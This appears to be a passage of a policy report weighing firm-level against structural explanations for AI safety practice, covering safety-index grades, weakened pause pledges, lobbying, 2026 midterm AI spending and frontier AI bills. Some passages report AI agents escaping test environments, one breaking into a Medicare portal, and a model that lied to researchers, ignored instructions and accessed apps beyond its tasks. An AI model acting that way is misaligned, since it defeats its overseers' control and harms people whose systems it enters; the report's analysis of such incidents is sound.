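AI companies' own records are more direct evidence than studies that use volunteers or small language models as stand-ins. Comparing firms that face the same rivals, customers and investors comes close to a natural test of the swap question, which asks whether another firm in the same position would have done the same. If the firms behave very differently, market pressure can't fully explain their behavior. But if companies with different founders and cultures all change in the same direction, they are probably responding to something they share.

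### Differences within one market

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute assessed nine companies using 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test models before release and whether employees can safely report concerns. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domain scores to get each company's overall score.

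| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Overall grade since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ | Same |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D | Same |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | Up |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | Same |
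| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F | Down |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | Down |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | New |

Anthropic and xAI are both American, sell rival chatbots and need the same scarce chips, yet their scores are two full grades apart. Companies evidently have a good deal of choice despite competition. The exception is existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), where no company scored above a D+. Competition may keep every company from spending enough on that problem. Or perhaps nobody yet knows how to solve it, in which case neither new managers nor a new market structure would help much.

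The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims or easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. Outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, sixteen days before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, so OpenAI's second place doesn't reflect that breach.

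Safety rankings also depend on what is being measured. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of saying it doesn't know, among the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. Its October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* puts this rate at 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A November article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, gives 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google came third in the safety index, but its models guess far less often than those of the two companies ranked above it.

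The comparison is slightly uneven because Artificial Analysis ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort, which lets a model do the most reasoning before it answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that fails on 10 questions in 100 and guesses on 59 percent of them gives about six wrong answers, and so does one that fails on 55 and guesses on 11 percent of them.

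Still, the gap is hard to square with the idea that commercial pressure forces developers to build overconfident models. Sanders and Schneier observed that developers have done less to fix overconfidence than other faults, and suspected commercial motives. If admitting ignorance were ruinous for business, Google would have had a strong reason to train its models not to do it. Gemini 4 Carbon went to the top of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, which shows that a developer can reduce guessing and still have a leading model. But the ranking measures ability, so it doesn't show how reducing guessing affects sales.

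The Chinese developer Moonshot did give up some performance. According to The Next Web's October 2026 report *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot kept about five sixths of the improvement. Most customers who want a coding assistant would probably not notice the difference.

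Moonshot also had particular reasons to act before release. It publishes its models' weights, so anyone who downloads a model can remove many of its safeguards but can't easily restore knowledge the model never acquired. And US policymakers had debated a ban on open weights only months earlier. The decision may therefore reflect Moonshot's values, its business model or its fear of American law, and only the values are specific to the people who run the company.

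### Similar retreats at different companies

The companies look much more alike in how they have changed over time than in their grades. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute describes Anthropic's original responsible scaling policy as a promise to stop building models if their capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, reasoning that a company that stops alone lets less careful ones get ahead. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the companies had added "competitor-contingent conditions".

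AI companies had set conditions of this kind before the February change. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate protections. In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that its use of its own safety protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its revised framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.

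A conditional promise has some value. If three companies each promise to keep their safeguards unless another drops them, and each believes the others, all three can keep them. But these conditions can also make the most careful developers' safeguards depend on what the least careful one does. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safeguards on models that are dangerously good at hacking. The best open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so within about half a year a fourth company could release a model with similar abilities and safeguards that users can remove. Each of the three would then have an argument for relaxing its own safeguards. Moonshot's removal of attack material helps delay such a release, but the three leaders don't control whether the next open-weight developer does the same.

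These retreats suggest that the companies were responding to shared conditions, though not necessarily to competition. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while models are weak. Once a model approaches the danger threshold, keeping the pledge means giving up revenue, and even a monopolist might break it to avoid that. The companies also read each other's policies, so one retreat makes the next less embarrassing. Politics may have contributed too. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and all reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The customer there was a government, which can put pressure on companies whether or not they have competitors.

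Another reading is that the February revision changed little except how Anthropic presents itself. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, thinks the company's policy was weak from the start because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already do. In her view, Anthropic is now dropping a "veneer of safety". If she is right, the revision is weaker evidence of what competition does to a careful firm, because Anthropic was never as careful as its reputation suggested.

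Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, did research there and at OpenAI over three years. He thinks neither company is acting responsibly, but for different reasons, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". If two such different cultures produce similar behaviour, changing a company's culture may not achieve much. However, Coxon is one person who left in protest, and colleagues who stayed might describe both companies differently.

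Containment has also failed at several AI companies. Besides the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI systems at Meta had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet without permission. It is harder to blame any one company's engineers when three companies have had the same failure, but it is unclear from these incidents whether all three were hurrying or whether capable agents are just difficult to contain.

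### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI gave up a lead at least twice in 2026, although in a simple model of racing, a company that can't trust its rivals never does. In August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, including a large training run. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

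OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, three weeks after announcing the slowdown, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had by then concluded that the model did meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, but judged that stronger protections made release acceptable.

The second, more drastic decision came in late September, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

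OpenAI's decision to cancel the agent looks like a real sacrifice, but it is hard to say how much was for the public's benefit. Businesses don't want an agent that lies to them and opens apps without permission, so a company that cared only about profit might also have cancelled it. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for earlier intrusions by its agents. It also had plenty else to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, and it had GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A better test would be a model that customers wanted badly and that mainly endangered other people. GPT-6 Astra was closer to that, and OpenAI released it after a delay of weeks.

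Anthropic has turned down money more directly. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal may have helped Anthropic recruit staff or win other customers, but a company under irresistible pressure to earn revenue would have signed. Some apparent restraint is involuntary, so a release record alone doesn't show whether a company was cautious or the government stopped it. For example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of its release in June.

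### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers allege that Anthropic warns recursive self-improvement could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety image to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an unusually mixed group of signers, from AI safety researchers and ethicists to people who want AI built as fast as possible.

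The signers say in their preamble that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They don't claim that Anthropic behaves worse, and say they single it out because it alone presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, also warns of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

Replacing Anthropic with a rival would leave two of these problems in place, because other developers are also pursuing recursive self-improvement and at least three others have weakened their pledges. The charge of misleading branding is different, since a company that made no special claim to safety couldn't mislead anybody with it. The ordinary firm-level remedy for misleading branding is to enforce the law against deceiving investors and customers. This would make Anthropic's descriptions of itself more accurate,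 but it wouldn't slow the race.

Several people connected with the safety index signed the statement, including Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre, its chief executive, and David Krueger, one of the seven graders. The index nevertheless ranks Anthropic first. These positions are compatible because the top grade is only a C+, and because the index mostly grades companies' precautions, not how fast they build more powerful systems. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Someone who thinks Anthropic will be the first to build something nobody can control could believe that and still agree with every grade in the index.

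Anthropic defends itself by saying that it is creating a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety. Amodei had made the argument at greater length in October, in reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Amodei says he has learned from experience that the strategy works far better when the company pursuing it is at the frontier. He lists decisions that he says cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He concedes that the company made some mistakes, but defends the February revision as giving it necessary flexibility.

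If the race to the top works, rivals should become safer over time. Several developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic introduced its own in 2023, and *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a mostly critical essay, concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. But of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in winter 2025, four had lower grades by summer 2026, three had the same grade and one had a higher grade. The expert graders may have become stricter as models became more dangerous, so the lower grades don't prove that practices got worse. Rivals that imitate a leader's good policies can also follow when it weakens them.

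CA23 interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to do safety research before going further. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. That might be enough time to fix a known fault, but it is very little time to solve an open research problem.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit in 2026. Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) argues that good intentions could make racing worse. The argument starts from the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If that is true, keeping Anthropic ahead becomes an altruistic duty, and almost any compromise that does so becomes easier to justify. The same belief requires a low opinion of the competitors. If OpenAI turned out to be reasonably trustworthy, Anthropic would lose much of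 its safety case for moving fast, so its staff have a reason not to notice signs of competitors' good faith.

Zarkesh notes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh also praises the company for recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. These sacrifices do not fit the theory well, since it predicts that Anthropic will very rarely risk falling behind. They fit better if public criticism or a change in its rivals' behaviour had already begun to alter the company's calculations.

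The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests why distrust matters even between well-meaning companies. With a lead of 0.2, the leader has to cut its safety level from 0.4 to 0.25 if the follower's enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, meaning that the follower now sees the leader's victory as nearly a disaster. The result is the same whether the follower hates losing because it wants the profit or because it doubts the leader's morals. An idealistic company can therefore make its rivals less safe by distrusting them.

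Zarkesh's explanation partly supports both sides of the dispute. Anthropic holds the distorting belief, but the belief would have little effect without rivals to fear. Better managers might resist it, and so might the same managers in a calmer market. The explanation is also hard to refute, because any reason Anthropic gives for distrusting a rival can look like further evidence of the belief, even though rivals are sometimes untrustworthy.

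In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who signed the statement, argues that a company building superintelligence because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly leave it no choice. Anthropic can reply that it has called for a coordinated slowdown, and critics can answer that its other lobbying conflicts with that call.

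### Why the companies' records cannot settle the question

These arguments all rest on a handful of companies, which is too few for statistics. Suppose someone predicts that developers with more independent boards are safer, and the ranking of the three leading developers matches the prediction exactly. Three companies can be ranked in six different orders, so the match would happen by luck one time in six. Researchers usually want that chance below one in twenty, which no ranking of three companies can achieve.

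Using all nine companies in the index is of limited help. The three leading American developers took the top three places, which would happen in a random ranking one time in 84. But those three probably also have more safety researchers than most of the others and attract more attention from journalists, and we can't tell from the ranking which of these traits matters. Anyone who looks at the ranking first and then searches for an explanation is also likely to find one. With 58 unrelated traits, each shared by exactly three of the nine companies, there would be an even chance that at least one matched the top three by luck.

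The companies are also not independent of one another. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, researchers move between the two, and every developer can copy the others' published policies. We can therefore learn less from comparing these nine companies than we could from comparing nine unrelated ones.

Anthropic's lost Pentagon contract is enough to refute the claim that competition makes it impossible for any developer to turn down revenue. This one case can't show how often developers make such choices, or how much more often they would make them with fewer rivals.

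The conditions question is harder still, because it requires observing the same company in different surroundings. Anthropic's stock market flotation comes close to allowing this. But if the company cuts back on safety during 2027, it will be hard to tell whether its new shareholders are the cause, because by then its models will be more capable, its rivals will have released new ones and new laws may be in force. Researchers could compare any change at Anthropic with the change over the same months at Google DeepMind, whose parent company has had public shareholders since 2004. That would remove the influence of anything that affected both companies equally, but not the effect of a new chief executive, a lawsuit or a serious accident at just one of them. With only two companies, a single event of that kind could account for the whole difference.

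## Political spending, AI bills and public opinion

Structural reformers predict that powerful companies will defeat the rules meant for them or write those rules themselves. Nine AI companies are too few to test this statistically, but American law requires companies to disclose their lobbying spending, so researchers can look for the pattern across thousands of firms in every industry.

### Mergers and lobbying

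Cowgill and colleagues' model predicts more lobbying after certain mergers. They checked this prediction against records of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 1999 to 2017. They treated firms that would later merge as a single unit from the start, so that combining two lobbying budgets would not count as an increase. If one firm spent $100,000 on lobbying before the merger and the other spent $50,000, only spending above $150,000 after the merger would count as a rise.

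They analysed the data in two ways. One compares each unit before and after its mergers, allowing for its revenue, trends in its industry and the election calendar. The other uses economy-wide waves of mergers, which affect some companies more than others. Mergers increased lobbying in both analyses, by an average of $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms usually spent. The rise was larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry, as the model predicts. Donations through the companies' own political committees seemed to rise too, by $4,000 to $10,000, but that result is weaker.

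These estimates are imprecise. The best estimate from the first analysis, with all the controls, is about $69,000 per half-year, but the data are compatible with $14,000 to $124,000. Companies might also lobby harder simply to get a merger approved, but Cowgill and colleagues found little extra spending in the six months beforehand. They cite a study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong link between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth called the findings in an earlier version of the merger study intriguing but not yet robust enough for antitrust enforcers to use.

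Even if mergers increase lobbying, break-ups may not reduce it. Once a company in the data set up its own lobbying office, it lobbied in 87 percent of the half-years that followed. If a court split such a company in three, each part might well keep some of the lobbyists. Writing for VoxEU, Cowgill and colleagues describe antitrust, lobbying rules and campaign-finance rules as complementary, which suggests they don't expect antitrust to be enough on its own.

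### How companies influence AI policy

Lobbying spending measures how much companies try to influence policy, not whether they succeed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a stricter test for regulatory capture: a policy must harm the public interest and result from industry influence, so persuading officials to adopt a good rule doesn't count.

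In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. These are some of the channels of influence that the experts considered important, with the number of interviews (out of 17) in which each came up:

| Channel | Example | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Presenting regulation as a way to lose an "arms race" with China | 15 |
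| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university laboratories or lending them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about how a model was trained | 9 |
| Status | Politicians' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates | 4 |

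Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three talked about companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One of those three thought developers had no such aim because they were not yet making money from AI, a reason that is much weaker now. The counts reflect what experts had noticed, which may differ from the tactics that work best. For example, experts can easily see advocacy but may not notice when a company withholds information.

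Cheng and Tanglis, cited by Wei and colleagues, analyzed lobbying disclosures and found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. In Brussels, 77 percent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered that year were with industry. Most other policy seems to have the same imbalance. Business accounted for 87 percent of all American lobbying spending in 2019, according to figures in the merger study.

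Newer research has looked at particular channels of influence. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* categorizes the industry's methods and compares them with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. When a US agency plans a rule, it generally has to invite and consider public comments, and critics fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. To test this, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 government proposals and requests for information about AI.

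They found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Comments alone therefore don't appear to give companies control of the evidence. But a citation count can't show whom officials believed, and a company may persuade them with inside knowledge that needs no citation. Earlier research on comments in general is mixed. Tran and colleagues mention studies in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

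### The 2026 midterm elections

Donations came up as an important channel in only four of the 2024 interviews. Two years later, the AI industry's political spending was itself a campaign issue. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) traces the industry's strategy to cryptocurrency companies, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The strategy is to raise a large fund, then reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish unfriendly ones so that other politicians take note.

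Two rival networks dominated the AI spending. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Public First, founded months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit tied to Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. The condition has limited force, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and save other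 donors' money for elections.

Meta also funds super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google both support another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The article quotes the researcher Molly White, who thinks the hostility between the two main networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". If she is right, competition between AI companies has increased political spending, which formal models suggest can happen when rivals want different laws.

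Leading the Future's funding complicates the antimonopoly argument because much of it came from the personal fortunes of investors and one executive, not from a dominant company's profits. Splitting OpenAI in two would leave those fortunes intact. Limits on political money would address the problem more directly, if American courts allowed them.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, but that figure leaves out much of the money. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates, which include nonprofit advocacy groups as well as super PACs, had announced raising more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis for the Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million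 through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Voters often could not tell that an advertisement had anything to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven Texas congressional candidates, using bland names and advertisements that did not mention AI. Its two examples, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, belong to Public First, so supporters of regulation used this tactic too.

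The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, for a total of roughly $23 million. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million. The sources may have used different cut-off dates or lists of affiliated groups. Even on the lower total, Bores's supporters spent at least 60 percent more than Leading the Future did, so the sums do not suggest that the industry bought his defeat. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get an opponent of regulation for its money.

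**The general election.** Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The final share was probably somewhat higher, since Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million, or 6 percent of the $79 million, on Darline Graham alone. Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost.

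Many people concluded that the money had failed. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion piece, makes the same argument about spending by technology companies in general. Bores told the Intercept that the spending had served "to elevate the issue of AI".

### Why losing an election does not make money powerless

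Suppose that $4.8 million of advertising won Graham two extra percentage points and that she lost by five. The advertising would have worked even though she lost. Similarly, when a candidate backed by a super PAC wins a safe seat, we can't infer from the win whether the spending helped. Measuring the effect requires knowing what would have happened without the advertising, which a list of winners and losers can't show.

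The losses also came on a night when Republicans did badly and Democrats won control of Congress. Republicans backed by Public First lost along with those backed by Leading the Future, so the defeats can't all be read as votes against the industry's position on regulation. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) observed that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

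Winning seats may not be the main purpose of the spending. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI was and were avoiding close races. The super PACs may also have wanted the goodwill of people who were certain to be in Congress. In the experiment by Kalla and Broockman, congressional offices gave meetings with more senior staff to people described as donors, and a winner in a safe seat can offer such meetings for years.

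Attacks on one candidate can also frighten others. The $8.1 million spent against Bores comes to about $15,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress, a low price if it makes many of them hesitate to sponsor a strict AI bill. But those members also saw Bores attract at least $13 million in support. A legislator considering a strict bill now has to weigh the risk of opposition from one network against the chance of support from the other. The rival network therefore weakens the threat, but it also makes legislators more dependent on AI money from one side or the other.

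The election is better evidence against the stronger claim that AI money can get whatever it wants. Leading the Future had more money than most of its critics, a simple message and the freedom to choose its races, yet it had few obvious victories when the new Congress began. An unpopular industry appears to face limits on what it can buy through open political spending.

### Bills that have not become law

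The record in Congress is just as ambiguous. Members had introduced dozens of bills on AI by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None of the major proposals had become law by early December:

| Proposal | Main effect on AI companies | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption clause in a 2025 budget bill | Protection from state AI laws | The Senate removed it |
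| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Federal approval before deployment | Introduced in the Senate |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Federal audits, in exchange for a three-year limit on state rules | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, audits and emergency orders, with narrower preemption | Introduced in the House |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in other advanced development | Introduced |

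Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce them again.

The industry has also failed to get its own priority through Congress. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes a single national framework as the companies' central demand, and links their campaign spending to the Senate's removal of the preemption clause by a vote of 99 to 1 in July 2025. A structural reformer might see the stalemate in Washington as capture, but if AI money controlled Congress, the clause would presumably have survived. The stalemate leaves developers free of the federal rules they dislike, but exposed to the state laws they most want to override.

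An AI bill can stall without anyone bribing or threatening members of Congress. Congress passes only a few percent of the bills its members introduce, even when no industry objects. Supporters of a federal law also disagree about preemption. Some members will vote for AI rules only if the bill limits state laws, and others only if it does not.

Showing that money was responsible would require more specific evidence, such as legislators dropping their support after a super PAC entered their race, or changes to a bill's text that match a donor's requests. But a lack of such evidence would not rule out company influence. Companies can influence policy through agenda-setting, the channel the 2024 interviewees mentioned most. If they persuade legislators that a strong measure is unrealistic, nobody may draft it, leaving no stalled bill to count.

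### Anthropic's leaked draft

Companies can also shape the law by drafting it. *The Polarization Effect of Monopsonistic Lobbying* (2025) draws on a theory that lobbying is more like a subsidy than like buying votes, because lobbyists provide effort and expertise that a legislator would otherwise have to find. A congressional office with two or three people working on technology may welcome a finished bill. The subsidy need not change any votes, as the experiments by Camp and colleagues suggest, but it gives a company influence over the text that others start from.

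In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered critics in a four-point reply, which Mowshowitz reprints and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped would pass.

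The first dispute is about preemption. Anthropic has said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Cimino defended the draft's preemption as narrow because it left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved their common law on liability. He also promised to clarify that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz thinks the proposed federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state law.

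Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree more sharply about stopping dangerous models. The draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model and to support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is great enough to need safeguards against abuse, and compared the procedure to emergency measures against chemical or workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. The draft is weaker here than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary act without going to court first.

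Mowshowitz also objects that the evaluator, probably chosen by the developer, might be the government's only view inside the company. If the draft does let developers choose their evaluators, Anthropic left out its earlier proposal that government agencies assign them at random.

Cimino conceded more about the level of risk at which the rules would apply. The draft had copied this threshold from California law, and he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz regards the old thresholds as a compromise from a time when opponents of regulation were stronger, and sees no reason for Anthropic to keep offering the same terms.

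The draft shows a company trying to write its own rules, and the court requirement would benefit any developer that feared a sudden shutdown. It does not meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, because it has not produced a policy. Some of it would also bind Anthropic more tightly than current federal law does, and a company that wanted no regulation is unlikely to have written it. Within days of the leak, public criticism led to promises of changes. Such correction depends on outsiders seeing the text, which they did here only because somebody gave it to the press.

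### Money against opinion

Voters had a more direct say on data centres than on AI bills. Stan reports that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Such one-sided ballot results are hard to explain if companies can simply buy public consent.

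Votes on data centres are still a poor guide to which remedy people want. A voter might reject a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or water use and have no opinion on testing models or breaking up cloud companies. Places that hold such votes probably also have more opposition than average, since somebody had to care enough to put the question on the ballot. Anger at wealthy donors did not automatically become support for redistribution either. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that California's proposed wealth tax was trailing on the day after the election, even though several billionaires' candidates had lost elsewhere.

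Public anger may also be a weak check on technical rules, so the industry could lose most of its public fights and still get favourable technical provisions. A politician who supports an unpopular data centre risks losing votes at the next election. But very few voters will notice whether a bill makes the Commerce Department go to court before it can block a model, although that clause may matter far more to an AI company.

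For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and others in mid-2024 using the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds. When asked to choose up to three major gaps in the European Union's approach to AI, 55 percent included the concentration of power in the largest American companies and the threat of regulatory capture, while only 14 percent included excessive regulation. In the second round, 19 experts rated possible responses to concentrated power from 1 to 5. Public digital infrastructure averaged 4.42, stricter enforcement of competition rules 4.32, and building up large European AI companies only 2.79. One respondent pointed out that a European giant would face the same competitive pressures as an American one.

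The question had already assumed that concentrated power was a problem to solve, so this result does not clearly endorse structural reform. When the experts ranked broader priorities in the first round, antitrust and open-source policy came out almost level with testing and restricting advanced models. In the second round, they gave their highest score, 4.44, to providing enough money and staff to enforce the AI Act, which is firm-level regulation. The panel was also small and lopsided, with only 29 of the 203 people invited taking part and just three of those coming from industry.

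## What rules aimed at firms have achieved

The European experts gave their highest rating to money and staff for enforcing the AI Act, but these are worth funding only if enforcement changes what companies do. Governments have passed several laws aimed at AI developers, and other industries have been subject to comparable rules for decades. Companies can respond to a rule by producing documents without changing their conduct, and a rule can favor large firms over small ones whether or not it makes anyone safer.

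### Three laws for frontier developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Each developer writes its own framework but must then follow it. Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* says developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. Although the law is mainly about firms, it also includes a small structural reform by providing for a public computing cluster.

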